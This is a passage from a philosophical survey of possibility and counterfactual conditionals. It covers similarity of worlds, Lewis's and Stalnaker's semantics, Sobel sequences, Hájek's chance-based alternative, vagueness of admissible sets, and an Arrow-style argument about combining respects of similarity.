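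For example, let the distance between two worlds be the difference between their lowest temperatures last night, and let r be 2 degrees. The plants in a greenhouse die if the temperature falls below zero. The actual low was 3 degrees, so every world within r has a low between 1 and 5. The plants survive in all of these worlds, so they could not easily have died. But if the low had been 1 degree, they could easily have died, because a world with a low of −1 is within r of that one. Their survival is therefore necessary but not necessarily necessary, and principle 4 fails.

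### Distance as shared history

Esteves (2025), in *A Logic of Stability*, uses a kind of distance that makes accessibility transitive. An *ultrametric* replaces the condition about detours with a stricter one:

d(w, u) ≤ max(d(w, v), d(v, u)).

If one world is within r of a second, and the second is within r of a third, the first is within r of the third. "Within r" is then reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so necessity within r obeys S5. The worlds within r of a given world form a *ball*. Every world in a ball is a centre of it, so the same propositions are necessary within r at every world in the ball.

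In Esteves's main example, a world is an endless sequence of ones and zeros that records whether each event in a series happened. The distance between two worlds is 1/2ⁿ, where n is the first place at which their sequences differ. Worlds are therefore closer the longer they share a history. A short version might record only whether it rained on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. If it rained on all three days, the actual world is 111, and the results are these:

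| Distance | Worlds within it | Necessary at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 111, 110 | rain on Monday, rain on Tuesday |
| 1/4 | 111, 110, 101, 100 | rain on Monday |
| 1/2 | all eight | rain on none of the days |

Esteves calls a truth more *stable* the further one can go from the actual world without reaching a world where it is false. Monday's rain is more stable here than Tuesday's. A nested claim of necessity is equivalent to a single claim that uses the larger of the two distances. For example, "it is necessary within 1/8 that P is necessary within 1/4" is equivalent to "P is necessary within 1/4".

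Esteves also argues that if two propositions are both true at some world, one must entail the other, because whenever two sets in an ultrametric space overlap, one contains the other. That is true of balls, but not of sets in general. For example, "It rains on Monday" and "It rains on Tuesday" are both true at world 111, but neither entails the other.

This distance depends only on when two histories diverged, not on how easily they could have done so. In the example, Monday's rain is more stable than Tuesday's only because it came first. Similarly, if a coin landed heads on Monday and a well-built bridge stood firm on Tuesday, the coin's landing heads would be the more stable fact, provided that the bridge falls in some world with the same Monday. Esteves doesn't present this distance as the only notion of similarity, and an ordinary metric suits the greenhouse better because small differences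 in temperature add up. Whether principle 4 holds for close possibility depends on what the distance measures.

### Luck and risk

The philosopher Mark Sainsbury used easy possibility in 1997 to explain part of what knowledge requires. Someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. Suppose a man looks at a stopped clock that shows three o'clock, and it happens to be three. His belief is true, but he doesn't know the time, because in a very similar world he looks a minute later and gets it wrong.

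Duncan Pritchard applies the same idea to luck and risk. Roughly, an event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in many of the closest others, and a bad event is a serious risk if it happens in a world close to ours. To separate closeness from probability, Pritchard compares two hidden bombs. One will explode if certain numbers win the lottery. The other will explode if several bizarre coincidences all occur, such as a hopeless horse winning a famous race by an enormous margin. Each bomb has about a one in fourteen million chance of exploding. Pritchard thinks the lottery bomb is the greater risk, because only a few balls would have to fall differently for it to explode.

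But risk can't depend only on closeness. Suppose a third bomb will explode if someone draws a particular ticket from a drum of one hundred. The nearest world where it explodes seems no nearer than the nearest world where the lottery bomb does, since in both cases a small object lands slightly differently. Yet anyone forced to sit beside one of these two bombs would choose the lottery bomb. Pritchard could instead measure risk by the share of nearby worlds that contain an explosion. But if there are infinitely many nearby worlds, he needs some way to weigh them, and weights that give the right answer for the hundred tickets will look very much like probabilities.

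A simpler explanation for the comparison between the first two bombs may be that people don't believe the stated odds for the bizarre coincidences. Closeness seems to explain the word "easily" better than it measures risk.

### Why one distance won't do for conditionals

The same fixed set might also give the meaning of counterfactuals. On this account, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in every admissible world where A is true. Logicians call this a *strict* conditional. Lewis (1973), in *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility*, argues that no single admissible set can work, whatever its size. The difficulty comes from lists of conditionals that philosophers call *Sobel sequences*, after Howard Sobel. Lewis gives this one in a book from the same year:

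1. If Otto had come to the party, it would have been lively.
2. If Otto and Anna had come, it would have been dreary.
3. If Otto, Anna and Waldo had come, it would have been lively.

All three could be true of the same party. Suppose there are four worlds, ordered from most to least similar to the actual one. In world a, the actual world, none of the three guests comes. In world b, Otto comes alone and the party is lively. In world c, he comes with Anna and it is dreary. In world d, all three come and it is lively.

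| Admissible set | Conditional 1 | Conditional 2 | Conditional 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | true | vacuously true | vacuously true |
| a, b, c | false because of c | true | vacuously true |
| a, b, c, d | false because of c | false because of d | true |

The vacuous truths are as worthless as the one about the match and the frog, because the antecedent (the "if" part) holds in no admissible world. The problem isn't limited to these four worlds. Every world where Otto and Anna both come is a world where Otto comes. So if the party is lively in every admissible world where Otto comes, and dreary in every admissible world where both come, there can't be any admissible worlds where both come.

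Lewis's remedy is to let the antecedent determine how far the set reaches. Someone who wonders what would happen if he let go of his pen can ignore worlds with a different law of gravity, but he can't ignore them if he wonders what would happen if the planets moved in spirals. We can't avoid choosing which worlds to include by supposing that the antecedent is true and everything else stays the same. If Caesar had not crossed the Rubicon, his ambitions, his orders or the sound of the oars would also have been different.

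Lewis uses a nested series of *spheres* around each world rather than a single set. Every world inside a sphere is closer to the central world than any world outside it. In the party example, the spheres around a are {a}, {a, b}, {a, b, c} and the set of all four worlds. To evaluate a conditional, we move outward to the first sphere that contains a world where the antecedent is true, and check whether the consequent is true in every such world in that sphere. For the first conditional we stop at {a, b}, where the party Otto attends is lively. For the second we go on to {a, b, c}, where the only party with both guests is dreary. For the third we go on to the largest sphere, which adds d. All three conditionals are non-vacuously true.

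Some inferences that a fixed set would guarantee now fail. *A Theory of Conditionals* (Stalnaker 1968) gives an example about J. Edgar Hoover, then head of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist. If he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor. In the nearest world where Hoover is a communist, he is American, and the nearest world where he is Russian by birth is less similar to the actual one.

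### One closest world or several?

Stalnaker reached a similar theory a few years before Lewis. He starts from how people decide whether to believe a conditional. They add the antecedent to their beliefs, adjust those beliefs as needed to keep them consistent, and see whether the consequent is then true. Stalnaker replaces the adjusted beliefs with a possible world. A *selection function* f takes an antecedent A and a world w and picks out one world, f(A, w), where A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from w. "If A were so, C would be so" is true at w when C is true at f(A, w).

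Stalnaker imposes four conditions on f:

- A is true at f(A, w).
- If A is impossible, f selects an "absurd world" where everything is true, and it selects that world in no other case.
- If A is already true at w, then f(A, w) is w itself.
- If B is true at f(A, w) and A is true at f(B, w), then f selects the same world for both.

The last condition keeps the ordering consistent. Without it, f could rank one world ahead of another for one antecedent and behind it for a different antecedent.

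Lewis objects that there may be no single closest world. The composer Georges Bizet was French and Giuseppe Verdi was Italian. If the closest worlds where they are compatriots include one where both are French and one where both are Italian, Lewis counts both "if they had been compatriots, they would have been French" and "if they had been compatriots, they would have been Italian" as false. He still counts it as true that they would have been one or the other. Stalnaker's function must select a single world, so one of the two conditionals is true on his account.

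Ordinary speech gives Stalnaker some support. People deny "if Kennedy were alive, we wouldn't be in this mess" by saying that we *would* be, as if one of the two had to be true. Lewis answers that people can also deny the claim by saying that if Kennedy were alive, we *might* be in this mess anyway. If one of "would" and "would not" always had to be true, it would be hard to explain how this "might" differs from "would".

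Stalnaker later allowed that nothing may settle which world f selects. Lewis (1981) explains in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals* that where he sees a tie between worlds, Stalnaker sees several orderings that break it in different ways. A conditional is true for Lewis exactly when it is true for Stalnaker on every way of breaking the ties. They still disagree about conditionals that are true on some ways of breaking the ties and false on others, which Lewis counts as false and Stalnaker as indeterminate.

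Lewis also doubts that there must be any closest world at all. Suppose he had been over seven feet tall. A world where he is seven feet and half an inch is closer to reality than one where he is an inch over, a quarter of an inch is closer still, and so on without end. His official definition therefore doesn't mention closest worlds:

"If A were so, C would be so" is true at w if some world where A and C are both true is closer to w than any world where A is true and C is false. It is also true if A holds in no accessible world.

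If there are only finitely many worlds, Lewis's definition gives the same results as looking at all the closest ones. But Hájek (2025), in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, argues that the case of the tall man counts against the definition. It implies that if Lewis were over seven feet tall, he would be less than an inch over, less than half an inch over, less than a third, and so on for every fraction. Together, these consequents imply that he would be over seven feet tall by no amount at all, which is a contradiction. Lewis can reply that his definition lets us combine only finitely many consequents. But it is hard to see why each of them should be true if they can't all be true together. A better reply is that tiny differences in height don't affect closeness, so the definition doesn't produce the endless series of consequents.

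### Can context widen the set instead?

The Sobel sequence refutes the view that its conditionals are strict over a set that stays the same throughout the conversation. Ken Warmbrōd suggested in 1981 that the set changes from one sentence to the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals*, he proposed a rule of charity under which hearers adjust the set so that any consistent antecedent is true in at least one of its worlds. When someone mentions only Otto, the set can be {a, b}. Mentioning Anna then adds c, much as the critic's remark added options to the official's set. Each conditional is strict and is true over the set in force when someone says it.

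Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies found evidence for a view of this kind by reversing the order of the sentences. "If Otto and Anna had come, it would have been dreary. But if Otto had come, it would have been lively" sounds wrong. On Lewis's theory, both sentences are true in either order. But if the set has already expanded to include c, the second sentence is false, because in c Otto comes and the party is dreary.

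Defenders of similarity have tried to explain the oddity without giving up Lewis's truth conditions. Sarah Moss proposed in 2012 that the second sentence may be true but the speaker isn't entitled to say it. Once someone has raised the possibility that Anna comes too, a speaker who can't rule it out shouldn't assume that Otto would have come without her. This explains why the sentence sounds better from someone who knows that Otto and Anna never go to the same parties.

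Widening the set doesn't remove the need for similarity either. A rule that requires at least one world where Otto and Anna come doesn't determine which one, and adding every such world would include worlds where the party is on the moon. Warmbrōd adds the worlds that are at least as similar to ours as the most similar ones where the antecedent is true. For the first conditional in a conversation, those worlds are exactly Lewis's sphere. Gillies avoids an explicit ranking by similarity, but his theory still needs a way to determine which facts to keep when the antecedent conflicts with what people have been assuming.

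### What does similarity measure?

The logic of counterfactuals is little help in choosing an ordering. Hájek points out that ranking worlds by size, beauty or even *dissimilarity* would block the inference about Hoover just as well as ranking them by similarity, because any ordering blocks it if we look only at the first worlds in that ordering.

When we suppose something, some facts carry over into the imagined world. If there is a penny in my pocket, I would find one if I looked, because the penny stays where it is in the imagined world. Kratzer builds a theory of counterfactuals on lists of such facts. One world counts as closer than another when it keeps every listed fact that the other keeps, and at least one more. Lewis proves that, with finitely many worlds, this theory can do whatever an ordering of worlds can. We still have to decide which facts belong on the list.

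In 1973 Lewis relied on our ordinary sense of overall similarity to decide which worlds are closest to ours. Kit Fine showed in 1975 that this gives the wrong result for "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust". Suppose that this sentence is true and that no nuclear war ever happens. A world where Nixon presses the button and the signal fails is far more like ours than a world where civilisation ends, so on Lewis's account the sentence would be false.

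Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, answers that we shouldn't start from our untutored judgements about similarity. We should ask which ordering would make the right counterfactuals true. He supposes that the laws are deterministic and that the button is in perfect working order, and compares four kinds of world where Nixon presses it:

| World | Violations of our laws | Match with actual events |
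|---|---|---|
| Launch | a tiny one just before he presses | exact until then, very poor afterwards |
| Lawful | none | never exact, even in the remote past |
| Failed signal | a tiny one before, another after | exact until the first, close afterwards |
| Cover-up | a tiny one before, a vast one after | exact except for a short interval |

In the launch world, a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain in violation of the laws of nature, and everything afterward obeys those laws. Stopping the signal takes a second small miracle, but Nixon has still left a fingerprint on the button and a click on the tape, and light from the scene is on its way into space. In the cover-up world, all of these traces are gone. Removing each kind of trace takes a different sort of miracle, so the violation is large and varied.

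The launch world has to come out closest if the sentence about Nixon is true. Lewis gets this result by ranking four aims in order of importance:

1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of our laws.
2. Make the region of space and time that exactly matches ours as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations.
4. Secure approximate similarity in particular facts, which matters little or not at all.

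The first aim rules out the cover-up world, and the second rules out the lawful world. The launch and failed-signal worlds match ours exactly over the same region, but the launch world ranks closer under the third aim because it needs one fewer miracle. The absence of a holocaust is only an approximate similarity, so it is considered last.

Lewis's ranking treats the past and the future alike. He argues that the difference between them comes from the world itself, because it takes one small miracle to depart from our history and a great many to rejoin it. Adam Elga objected in 2001 that a small change can sometimes be enough to rejoin it. If we alter a few molecules in the state of the world five minutes after someone cracked an egg into a pan, and run the laws backwards, the altered state almost certainly comes from a bizarre past in which the egg was never cracked and the cooked egg assembled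 itself from its surroundings. A world with that past needs only one small miracle to match ours exactly from then on, so Lewis's ranking gives no clear reason to prefer the ordinary past to the bizarre one.

### Similar worlds that break our laws

If Lewis is right about Nixon, the most similar worlds where something different happens usually contain a small violation of our laws, though not of their own, since a law has no exceptions in its own world. Such worlds lie outside the set of worlds that obey our laws. That set includes worlds with a quite different past, which are not similar to ours. So neither the set of similar worlds nor the set of worlds that obey our laws contains the other, although we assumed for simplicity in the ten-world example that one did.

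So even if our laws of nature allow only one world, there may be another in which a tiny miracle makes me strike the match and it then lights normally.

The price is that "if Nixon had pressed the button, our laws would still have held" is false. Lange's account of laws requires it to be true, because Nixon's pressing the button is consistent with the laws. Someone who sides with Lange must accept something else that sounds odd. Under determinism, the actual past and the actual laws together rule out the pressing. If the laws would have held, then the past would have been different, and it would have been different at every earlier time. Lewis finds this worse, partly because we know far too little to work out what such a past would contain. (He grants that people do sometimes reason backwards from a changed present to a changed past.)

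The ranking also has trouble with smaller examples. Pavel Tichý described a man named Jones who always wears his hat when it rains and wears it at random when it doesn't. Today it is raining and he has it on. "If it had not been raining, he would have been wearing his hat" seems false, so the fact that he is wearing it shouldn't carry over. But suppose you decline to bet on a coin, which then lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" seems true, so the outcome does carry over. Lewis admitted that cases differed in this way and said he would like to know why.

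One explanation is that the hat depends on the rain, but the coin doesn't depend on the bet. Several philosophers and linguists have therefore replaced similarity with models of which facts depend on which. *Counterfactuals* describes an example that Lucas Champollion, Ivano Ciardelli and Linmin Zhang used in 2016 to argue for such a change. A light is on when two switches are both up or both down, and both are now up. "If switch A were down, the light would be off" is true, and the same holds for switch B. For both claims to be true, the closest worlds where one switch is down must be worlds where the other is still up. The closest worlds where the switches are not both up are then worlds where exactly one is down. So "If the switches were not both up, the light would be off" should also be true. But it doesn't seem true, since both switches might be down, and then the light would be on.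 No choice of weights can fix this, as long as "closest" has the same meaning in all three sentences.

### Chances instead of similarity

Hájek proposes to abandon similarity altogether. One of his objections concerns Lewis's second aim. Hájek didn't click his fingers at any time last year. A world where he clicks them in December matches ours for longer than one where he clicks them in June, because the match ends when he clicks them. Lewis's ranking therefore implies that if Hájek had clicked his fingers last year, he would have done so at the final stroke of midnight on New Year's Eve.

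The result is even stranger when there are real chances. One example is an atom of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, that didn't decay last year. Its chance of decaying in a given second was slightly lower for later seconds, because it might have decayed already. Yet the ranking selects the last second, which was the least likely time for the decay, though only about 5 percent less likely than the first.

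Lewis could require a lot of exact match instead of as much as possible. June would then rank equally with December. But requiring as much match as possible also keeps Nixon's past the same until just before he presses the button. If a lot were enough, worlds that departed from ours a year earlier would count too. A more promising repair is to require an exact match only until shortly before the period the antecedent mentions, and to treat all later departures alike. Lewis considers a similar rule but rejects it as a general account, partly because some suppositions, such as "if kangaroos had no tails", aren't about any particular time.

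An improbable but lawful series of random events could also remove every trace of what Nixon did. Lewis later added that such *quasi-miracles*, coincidences remarkable enough to look like a conspiracy, reduce similarity even though they break no law. Hájek objects with the example of a coin that is never tossed. Suppose that twenty heads in a row would be remarkable enough to count as a quasi-miracle, but nineteen would not. Lewis's view then implies that if the coin had landed heads nineteen times in a row, it would have landed tails on the next toss, which is the gambler's fallacy.

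Hájek's own truth condition uses the chance of C given A at a time t:

"If A were so, C would be so" is true when chₜ(C | A) = 1.

Here t is a "fork time" shortly before the period that A is about, but early enough that A would not have to come about abruptly. If there are finitely many relevant histories and each has some chance, the condition is that C is true in every history that matches ours up to t, has some chance of happening then, and makes A true. List and Pivato count these histories as possible at t. So Hájek also uses a restricted set of worlds, but he restricts it by the past and the chances, and no world in the set counts for less because it is unlike ours.

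This handles the atom well. It is false that the atom would have decayed in the last second, and true that it would more probably have decayed early in the year than late. For a fair coin that nobody tossed, both "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are false.

The drawback is that most of the counterfactuals people assert are false too. If someone had let go of a cup, there was a tiny chance that a gust of air would have held it up, so it is false that the cup would have fallen. Similarly, if there was any chance that Anna would have come along with Otto, it is false that the party would have been lively if he had come. Hájek accepts this, but thinks such claims are *approximately* true, as "France is hexagonal" is, because the chance of the stated outcome is close to 1.

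Hannes Leitgeb avoids this problem by requiring only a very high chance, but then we can't safely combine consequents. Suppose "very high" means at least 0.99, and that if someone had released a hundred cups, each would have had a 0.999 chance of falling, independently of the others. Then it is true of each cup that it would have fallen. But the chance that all of them would have fallen is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, so it is false that they all would have. Hájek's stricter condition lets us combine consequents, because if two outcomes each have a chance of 1, so does their combination.

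Determinism is a harder case for Hájek than for Lewis. If the past and the laws settled that Nixon wouldn't press the button, it seems that the chance of his pressing it was already zero, and the usual formula for conditional chance is undefined when the condition has zero chance. Lewis can use a small miracle to get a world where Nixon presses it. Hájek has to rely on chances that can lie between 0 and 1 even in a deterministic world, like those that physicists use for gases when they don't specify the position of every molecule. Many philosophers accept such chances, but others think they only measure ignorance. Suppositions about different laws are also difficult for Hájek, because we can't use our world's chances to work out what would happen if planets moved in spirals. The supposition that kangaroos have no tails raises a problem for both accounts, since it supplies neither the fork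 time that Hájek needs nor the date that Lewis's rule needs.

Hájek's criticism of the second aim seems right, since nothing about the supposition favours midnight. It is less clear that chance should replace similarity entirely. Gyenis's sleeper has a minute chance of levitating. If he actually stayed up reading, then on Hájek's view it is false that he would have stayed on the mattress had he gone to bed. A similarity theorist can exclude the levitation as too unlike anything that happens, but needs a way to do so that doesn't also exclude the twentieth head.

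## How vague is the edge of the set, and what follows?

The edge of an admissible set is often unclear. Hájek's coin example assumed that twenty heads in a row would be remarkable and nineteen would not, but nobody really thinks the line falls at any exact number.

The edge of the set can be vague even after context has settled which kind of set a claim concerns, so vagueness is a separate problem from context-dependence. A speaker can say whether "must" concerns the evidence or a rule. But even if everyone agrees that a claim is about what could *easily* have happened, a world may be neither clearly close enough to count nor clearly too remote. Asking the speaker won't help, because no speaker has an exact distance in mind.

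The edge of the set can be unclear because nobody has settled how similar a world must be to belong to it, or how much each kind of similarity counts. Even a set defined by the laws of nature may have an unclear edge if the laws are inexact.

### How similar is similar enough?

In the greenhouse example, last night's low was 3 degrees, and the distance between two worlds is the difference between their lows. Suppose basil dies if the low is 2 degrees or below, tomatoes if it is 0 or below, and cabbages if it is −2 or below. A plant's survival is necessary, in the sense of "could not easily have been false", if the plant survives in every world within distance r of the actual one. Suppose also that any r from 2 to 4 is a reasonable way to make "easily" exact. Each such choice is a *precisification*.

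| Proposition | Distance at which it first fails | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The basil survives | 1 | not necessary | not necessary | not necessary |
| The tomatoes survive | 3 | necessary | not necessary | not necessary |
| The cabbages survive | 5 | necessary | necessary | necessary |

According to *supervaluationism*, a claim is determinately true if it is true on every precisification, determinately false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. So it is determinately true that the cabbages' survival is necessary, and determinately false that the basil's is. It is indeterminate whether the tomatoes' survival is necessary, because it is necessary if r is below 3 but not if r is 3 or more.

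Indeterminate claims can combine into a claim that is determinately true. "Either the tomatoes could easily have died or they couldn't" is true for every r. If peppers die at −0.5, the nearest world where they die is at a distance of 3.5, so "if the tomatoes couldn't easily have died, neither could the peppers" is determinately true, although both halves are indeterminate.

Nested claims are vaguer than simple ones. Two steps of length r can lower the temperature by 2r, so the cabbages' survival is necessarily necessary only if 2r is less than 5. That holds when r is 2 but not when r is 4. So their survival is determinately necessary, but it is indeterminate whether it is necessarily necessary.

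Supervaluationism has an odd consequence for existence claims. On every precisification, some exact distance is the last that counts as close, so "there is an exact last distance" is determinately true, but no particular distance is determinately the last. Likewise, vagueness doesn't answer Hájek's coin objection to Lewis, because the objection works however we make "remarkable run" precise.

A rival theory uses *degrees of truth*. If a claim's degree is the share of radii on which it is true, "the tomatoes couldn't easily have died" is true to degree 0.5 and the same claim about the peppers to degree 0.75. These degrees show that the peppers were safer, while calling both claims "indeterminate" doesn't. But most degree theories calculate the degree of a compound from the degrees of its parts. "Not P" gets one minus the degree of P, and "P or Q" gets the higher of the two degrees. "Either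 the tomatoes could easily have died or they couldn't" then has degree 0.5, which seems too low for a claim that can't be false.

Both theories also draw sharp lines. For example, it is unclear why the reasonable radii should stop at exactly 4. Chen (2022), in *Fundamental Nomic Vagueness*, raises this objection to degrees of truth, which require an exact boundary between complete truth and slightly less. The boundary between clear and borderline cases seems to be vague too, a phenomenon called *higher-order vagueness*. Dorothy Edgington, who defends degrees, replies that the numbers are a theoretical tool and needn't match vagueness perfectly. A supervaluationist can say the same about the range from 2 to 4.

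*Epistemicists* hold that there is one correct radius, perhaps 3.2, and that nobody can find out what it is. If it is 3.2, the tomatoes could easily have died, and anyone who denies this is wrong. This view keeps ordinary logic intact, and higher-order vagueness is not a problem for it. But it is hard to explain what could make 3.2 correct rather than 3.3. The obvious candidate is how people use the word "easily", but that use doesn't seem precise enough. Epistemicists answer that use may fix an exact meaning in ways too complicated for anyone to trace.

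All three theories give the same results for the basil and the cabbages. Precisifications seem the most convenient for claims about necessity, because the definitions already take a set of worlds as input, so we only have to vary the set.

### How much does each respect count?

The greenhouse example measures similarity by temperature alone. But whole worlds resemble one another in many respects, and weighting those respects differently can give opposite answers. Lewis recalls a stock example about Julius Caesar commanding troops in the Korean War. Caesar would have used the atom bomb if we hold fixed the weapons of 1950, or catapults if we hold fixed what he knew. Lewis thinks it is right to say either, but not both together.

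His other example, which he borrows from P. B. Downing, concerns time. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after such a quarrel. So if Jim did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is normally generous, would help.

Lewis calls this second line of reasoning *backtracking*, because it runs from a changed present to a changed past. On what he calls the *standard resolution* of the vagueness, we keep the past as it was until shortly before the supposed event, so Jim somehow overcomes his pride and Jack refuses. On a backtracking resolution, we keep Jim's character and suppose the quarrel never happened. People often signal backtracking by saying "would have to have been" instead of "would have been".

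Someone who offers a backtracking argument gets hearers, by accommodation, to change which worlds they consider, but the change doesn't last. If we are then asked whether Jim loses anything through his pride, we say no, because Jack would refuse anyway, and that answer again assumes the quarrel happened. The sceptic's demon was much harder to dismiss. A plausible reason is that keeping the past fixed helps people decide what to do, so they return to it without being asked.

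Much of what Lewis describes as vagueness is context-dependence in the sense used here, since a speaker can say, for example, whether the quarrel is held fixed. But no speaker can give the exact weight of every respect of similarity, and Lewis grants that his ranking of respects leaves "plenty of unresolved vagueness". The ranking puts avoiding big violations of law ahead of avoiding small ones, for example, but doesn't specify how large a violation must be to count as big. The standard resolution also needs a short transition from the actual past to the supposed present. A match lying still a foot from the striking surface can't cover that foot instantly, so the past has to change a little before the match is struck, though nothing determines exactly how long before.

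Some respects of similarity may not matter at all. Lewis doesn't know how similar Wittgenstein's writings are to Heidegger's, but he is sure that the ratio of vowels to consonants is irrelevant. A single sentence can even involve two similarity orderings. "If Nixon had pressed the button, the world would be very different, but if he had pressed it and the signal had failed, it wouldn't be" seems true. If the same ordering both picked out the closest worlds and determined what counts as "very different", the worlds where the signal fails would be closer than those where it works. Nixon presses the button in the failed-signal worlds too, so the first half of the sentence would be false.

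### Can the respects be combined at all?

The weights might have a more serious problem than vagueness. Kroedel and Huber (2014), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, argue that if each respect of similarity only ranks the worlds, no acceptable method can combine these rankings into an overall one. Michael Morreau reached a similar result independently in 2010.

The argument adapts a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Respects of similarity take the place of voters, and worlds take the place of candidates. Kroedel and Huber propose four conditions on a method for combining the orders:

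- *Unanimity*: if one world is closer than another in every respect, it is closer overall.
- *Independence*: how two worlds compare overall depends only on how those two compare in each respect, and not on where other worlds rank.
- *Unrestricted domain*: the method gives an overall order for any combination of orders it receives.
- *No dictator*: there is no respect in which being closer always makes a world closer overall.

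Arrow's theorem implies that with three or more worlds, no method meets all four. Majority rule shows the kind of thing that goes wrong:

| Respect | Closest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | u | v | w |
| Past events | v | w | u |
| Present facts | w | u | v |

Suppose world u is closer than v in two respects out of three, v is closer than w in two, and w is closer than u in two. Majority rule then gives no closest world and no order. We could instead award points in each respect, two for first place and one for second. That always produces an order, but it violates independence, because moving a third world up or down can change how the other two compare.

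The theorem seems not to threaten Lewis, because he can accept a dictator. On the natural reading of his ranking, avoiding big violations of law always comes first, which makes that criterion a dictator. Kroedel and Huber reply that he offered the ranking only for deterministic worlds and the standard resolution of vagueness. It is doubtful that the ranking extends to suppositions such as kangaroos without tails. They think that, in general, a large difference in other respects can outweigh similarity in one. For example, a man with Caesar's nose may be less like Caesar overall than Pompey was.

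Another way to avoid the theorem is to restrict the combinations of orders. If the laws depend on particular facts, as Humeans believe, no two worlds can match in every particular fact and differ in their laws, so some combinations cannot arise. But the theorem needs only one conditional, in one context, whose relevant respects are independent of each other.

Kroedel and Huber's solution is to use numbers. In their example, a department hires whoever has the best publications. Alice gets the job, and the question is who would have got it if she had declined. Brenda has as many articles as Alice but no book. Charlotte has a book, like Alice, but no articles. Suppose that a book is worth ten articles:

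| Articles by Alice and Brenda | Brenda's distance from Alice | Charlotte's distance from Alice | Who would have got the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 each | 10 (one book) | 40 (forty articles) | Brenda |
| 2 each | 10 (one book) | 2 (two articles) | Charlotte |

In both cases Charlotte is closer to Alice in books and Brenda is closer in articles. The orders are the same, so a method that uses only orders and respects independence must give the same answer twice, and one of the answers will be wrong. The numbers tell the cases apart. For worlds in general, Kroedel and Huber give each world w a whole number rᵢ(w) for its distance from ours in each respect i, and add these up with weights mᵢ:

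r(w) = m₁r₁(w) + … + mₙrₙ(w) − MIN

MIN is the smallest of the sums, so the closest world gets 0. The method satisfies numerical versions of conditions like Arrow's. Because r orders the worlds, Lewis can keep his definition of counterfactuals.

The weights can stay vague, because valuing a book at any whole number of articles from 3 to 39 gives the answers in the table. In a case where Alice and Brenda have ten articles each, Brenda would have got the job if a book is worth fewer than ten articles, and Charlotte would have got it if a book is worth more. If both valuations are reasonable, it is indeterminate who would have got the job.

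Books and articles come in units, though, and it is less obvious how to count violations of law or weigh them against a stretch of shared history. Morreau thinks that many respects are *incommensurable*, meaning that no amount of one makes up for a loss in another. If someone who resembles you gains a pound, for example, Morreau doubts that there is even a rough answer to how much warmer or cooler that person must become to restore the resemblance.

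Kroedel and Huber say this is ordinary vagueness. Suppose Jones is heavier than you and much hotter. If he gains one kilogram, he only has to cool a little to make up for it, but if he gains a hundred, he has to cool much more. It is also clearer that cooling by one degree can't make up for a hundred kilograms than that it can't make up for one kilogram. If weight and temperature were incommensurable, all these comparisons should be equally unclear. This is a good answer for weight and temperature, but it doesn't show that every pair of respects has even a rough rate of exchange, and the formula needs one for each pair that matters to a conditional.

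### Are the laws exact?

A set defined by the laws of nature may also have these problems. Chen argues that at least one serious candidate for a law has no exact boundary, so some worlds are borderline cases of obeying it. Newton's equations, by contrast, are exact, since every possible path of a thrown ball either satisfies them or doesn't.

The candidate is the Past Hypothesis, the proposal that the universe began with very low entropy. The laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time, so they don't explain why ice melts in warm water and never re-forms there. A highly ordered beginning does explain this, given a suitable assumption about probabilities. Chen argues that the Past Hypothesis is a law. The second law of thermodynamics, roughly that entropy tends to increase, supports counterfactuals, such as that ice cubes would melt on Mars too. It depends partly on the Past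 Hypothesis, so if the Past Hypothesis were only an accident, the second law would be accidental as well. Barry Loewer adds that, given Adam Elga's example of the egg, Lewis needs such a law to explain why the past stays fixed under a counterfactual supposition.

"Very low" is vague. We could instead specify the initial entropy, temperature, volume and density as exact numbers, but Chen argues that the description would still be vague, because these quantities describe large numbers of particles only roughly. For example, the molecules of an ideal gas in equilibrium at temperature T have an average kinetic energy of (3/2)kT, where k is a constant. Equilibrium requires the molecules to be spread evenly, but a gas of 100 billion molecules almost never has exactly 50 billion in each half of its container, so we have to say "more or less evenly". One or two extra molecules on the left make no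 difference. A shift of 20 million might be a borderline case, but there is no exact number at which the borderline cases begin.

If the Past Hypothesis is a law, some worlds have an initial state that neither clearly obeys it nor clearly breaks it, so nomic possibility is vague. Lu's layers of possibility don't remove this vagueness, because a layer can have a vague edge too.

Chen objects that stipulating an exact boundary around the permitted initial states would be arbitrary in a way that the constants of physics aren't. A slightly different gravitational constant would make planets move differently. But if we shift the boundary slightly and the actual initial state stays inside, we change only which other worlds count as possible. Chen calls a boundary like this *untraceable*. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) presents a dilemma between a vague law and an untraceable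 one.

An epistemicist would accept the untraceable boundary and say that we can't know where it is. That is harder to believe about a law than about the word "easily". If the word has an exact meaning, our use of it may be what fixes that meaning, but if Chen is right about what laws are, they don't depend on us. Humeans can accept vague laws more easily, since they think laws summarize events, and a summary can be vague even if every event is exact.

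Others will deny that the Past Hypothesis is a law, because it describes how things began and not how they change. If they are right, the lawful worlds may have an exact edge. Chen doesn't think that laws have to be about change, but accepts that the conclusion is conditional: if the Past Hypothesis is a fundamental law, some fundamental laws are vague.

Physicists have faced a similar complaint about vagueness in quantum mechanics. In the textbook theory, a system follows one law until someone measures it and a different law during the measurement, but the theory has no exact definition of measurement. The physicist John Bell asked whether the second law could first apply once there was a single-celled creature, or only once there was someone with a PhD. Later versions of the theory remove the vagueness by giving measurement no special role.

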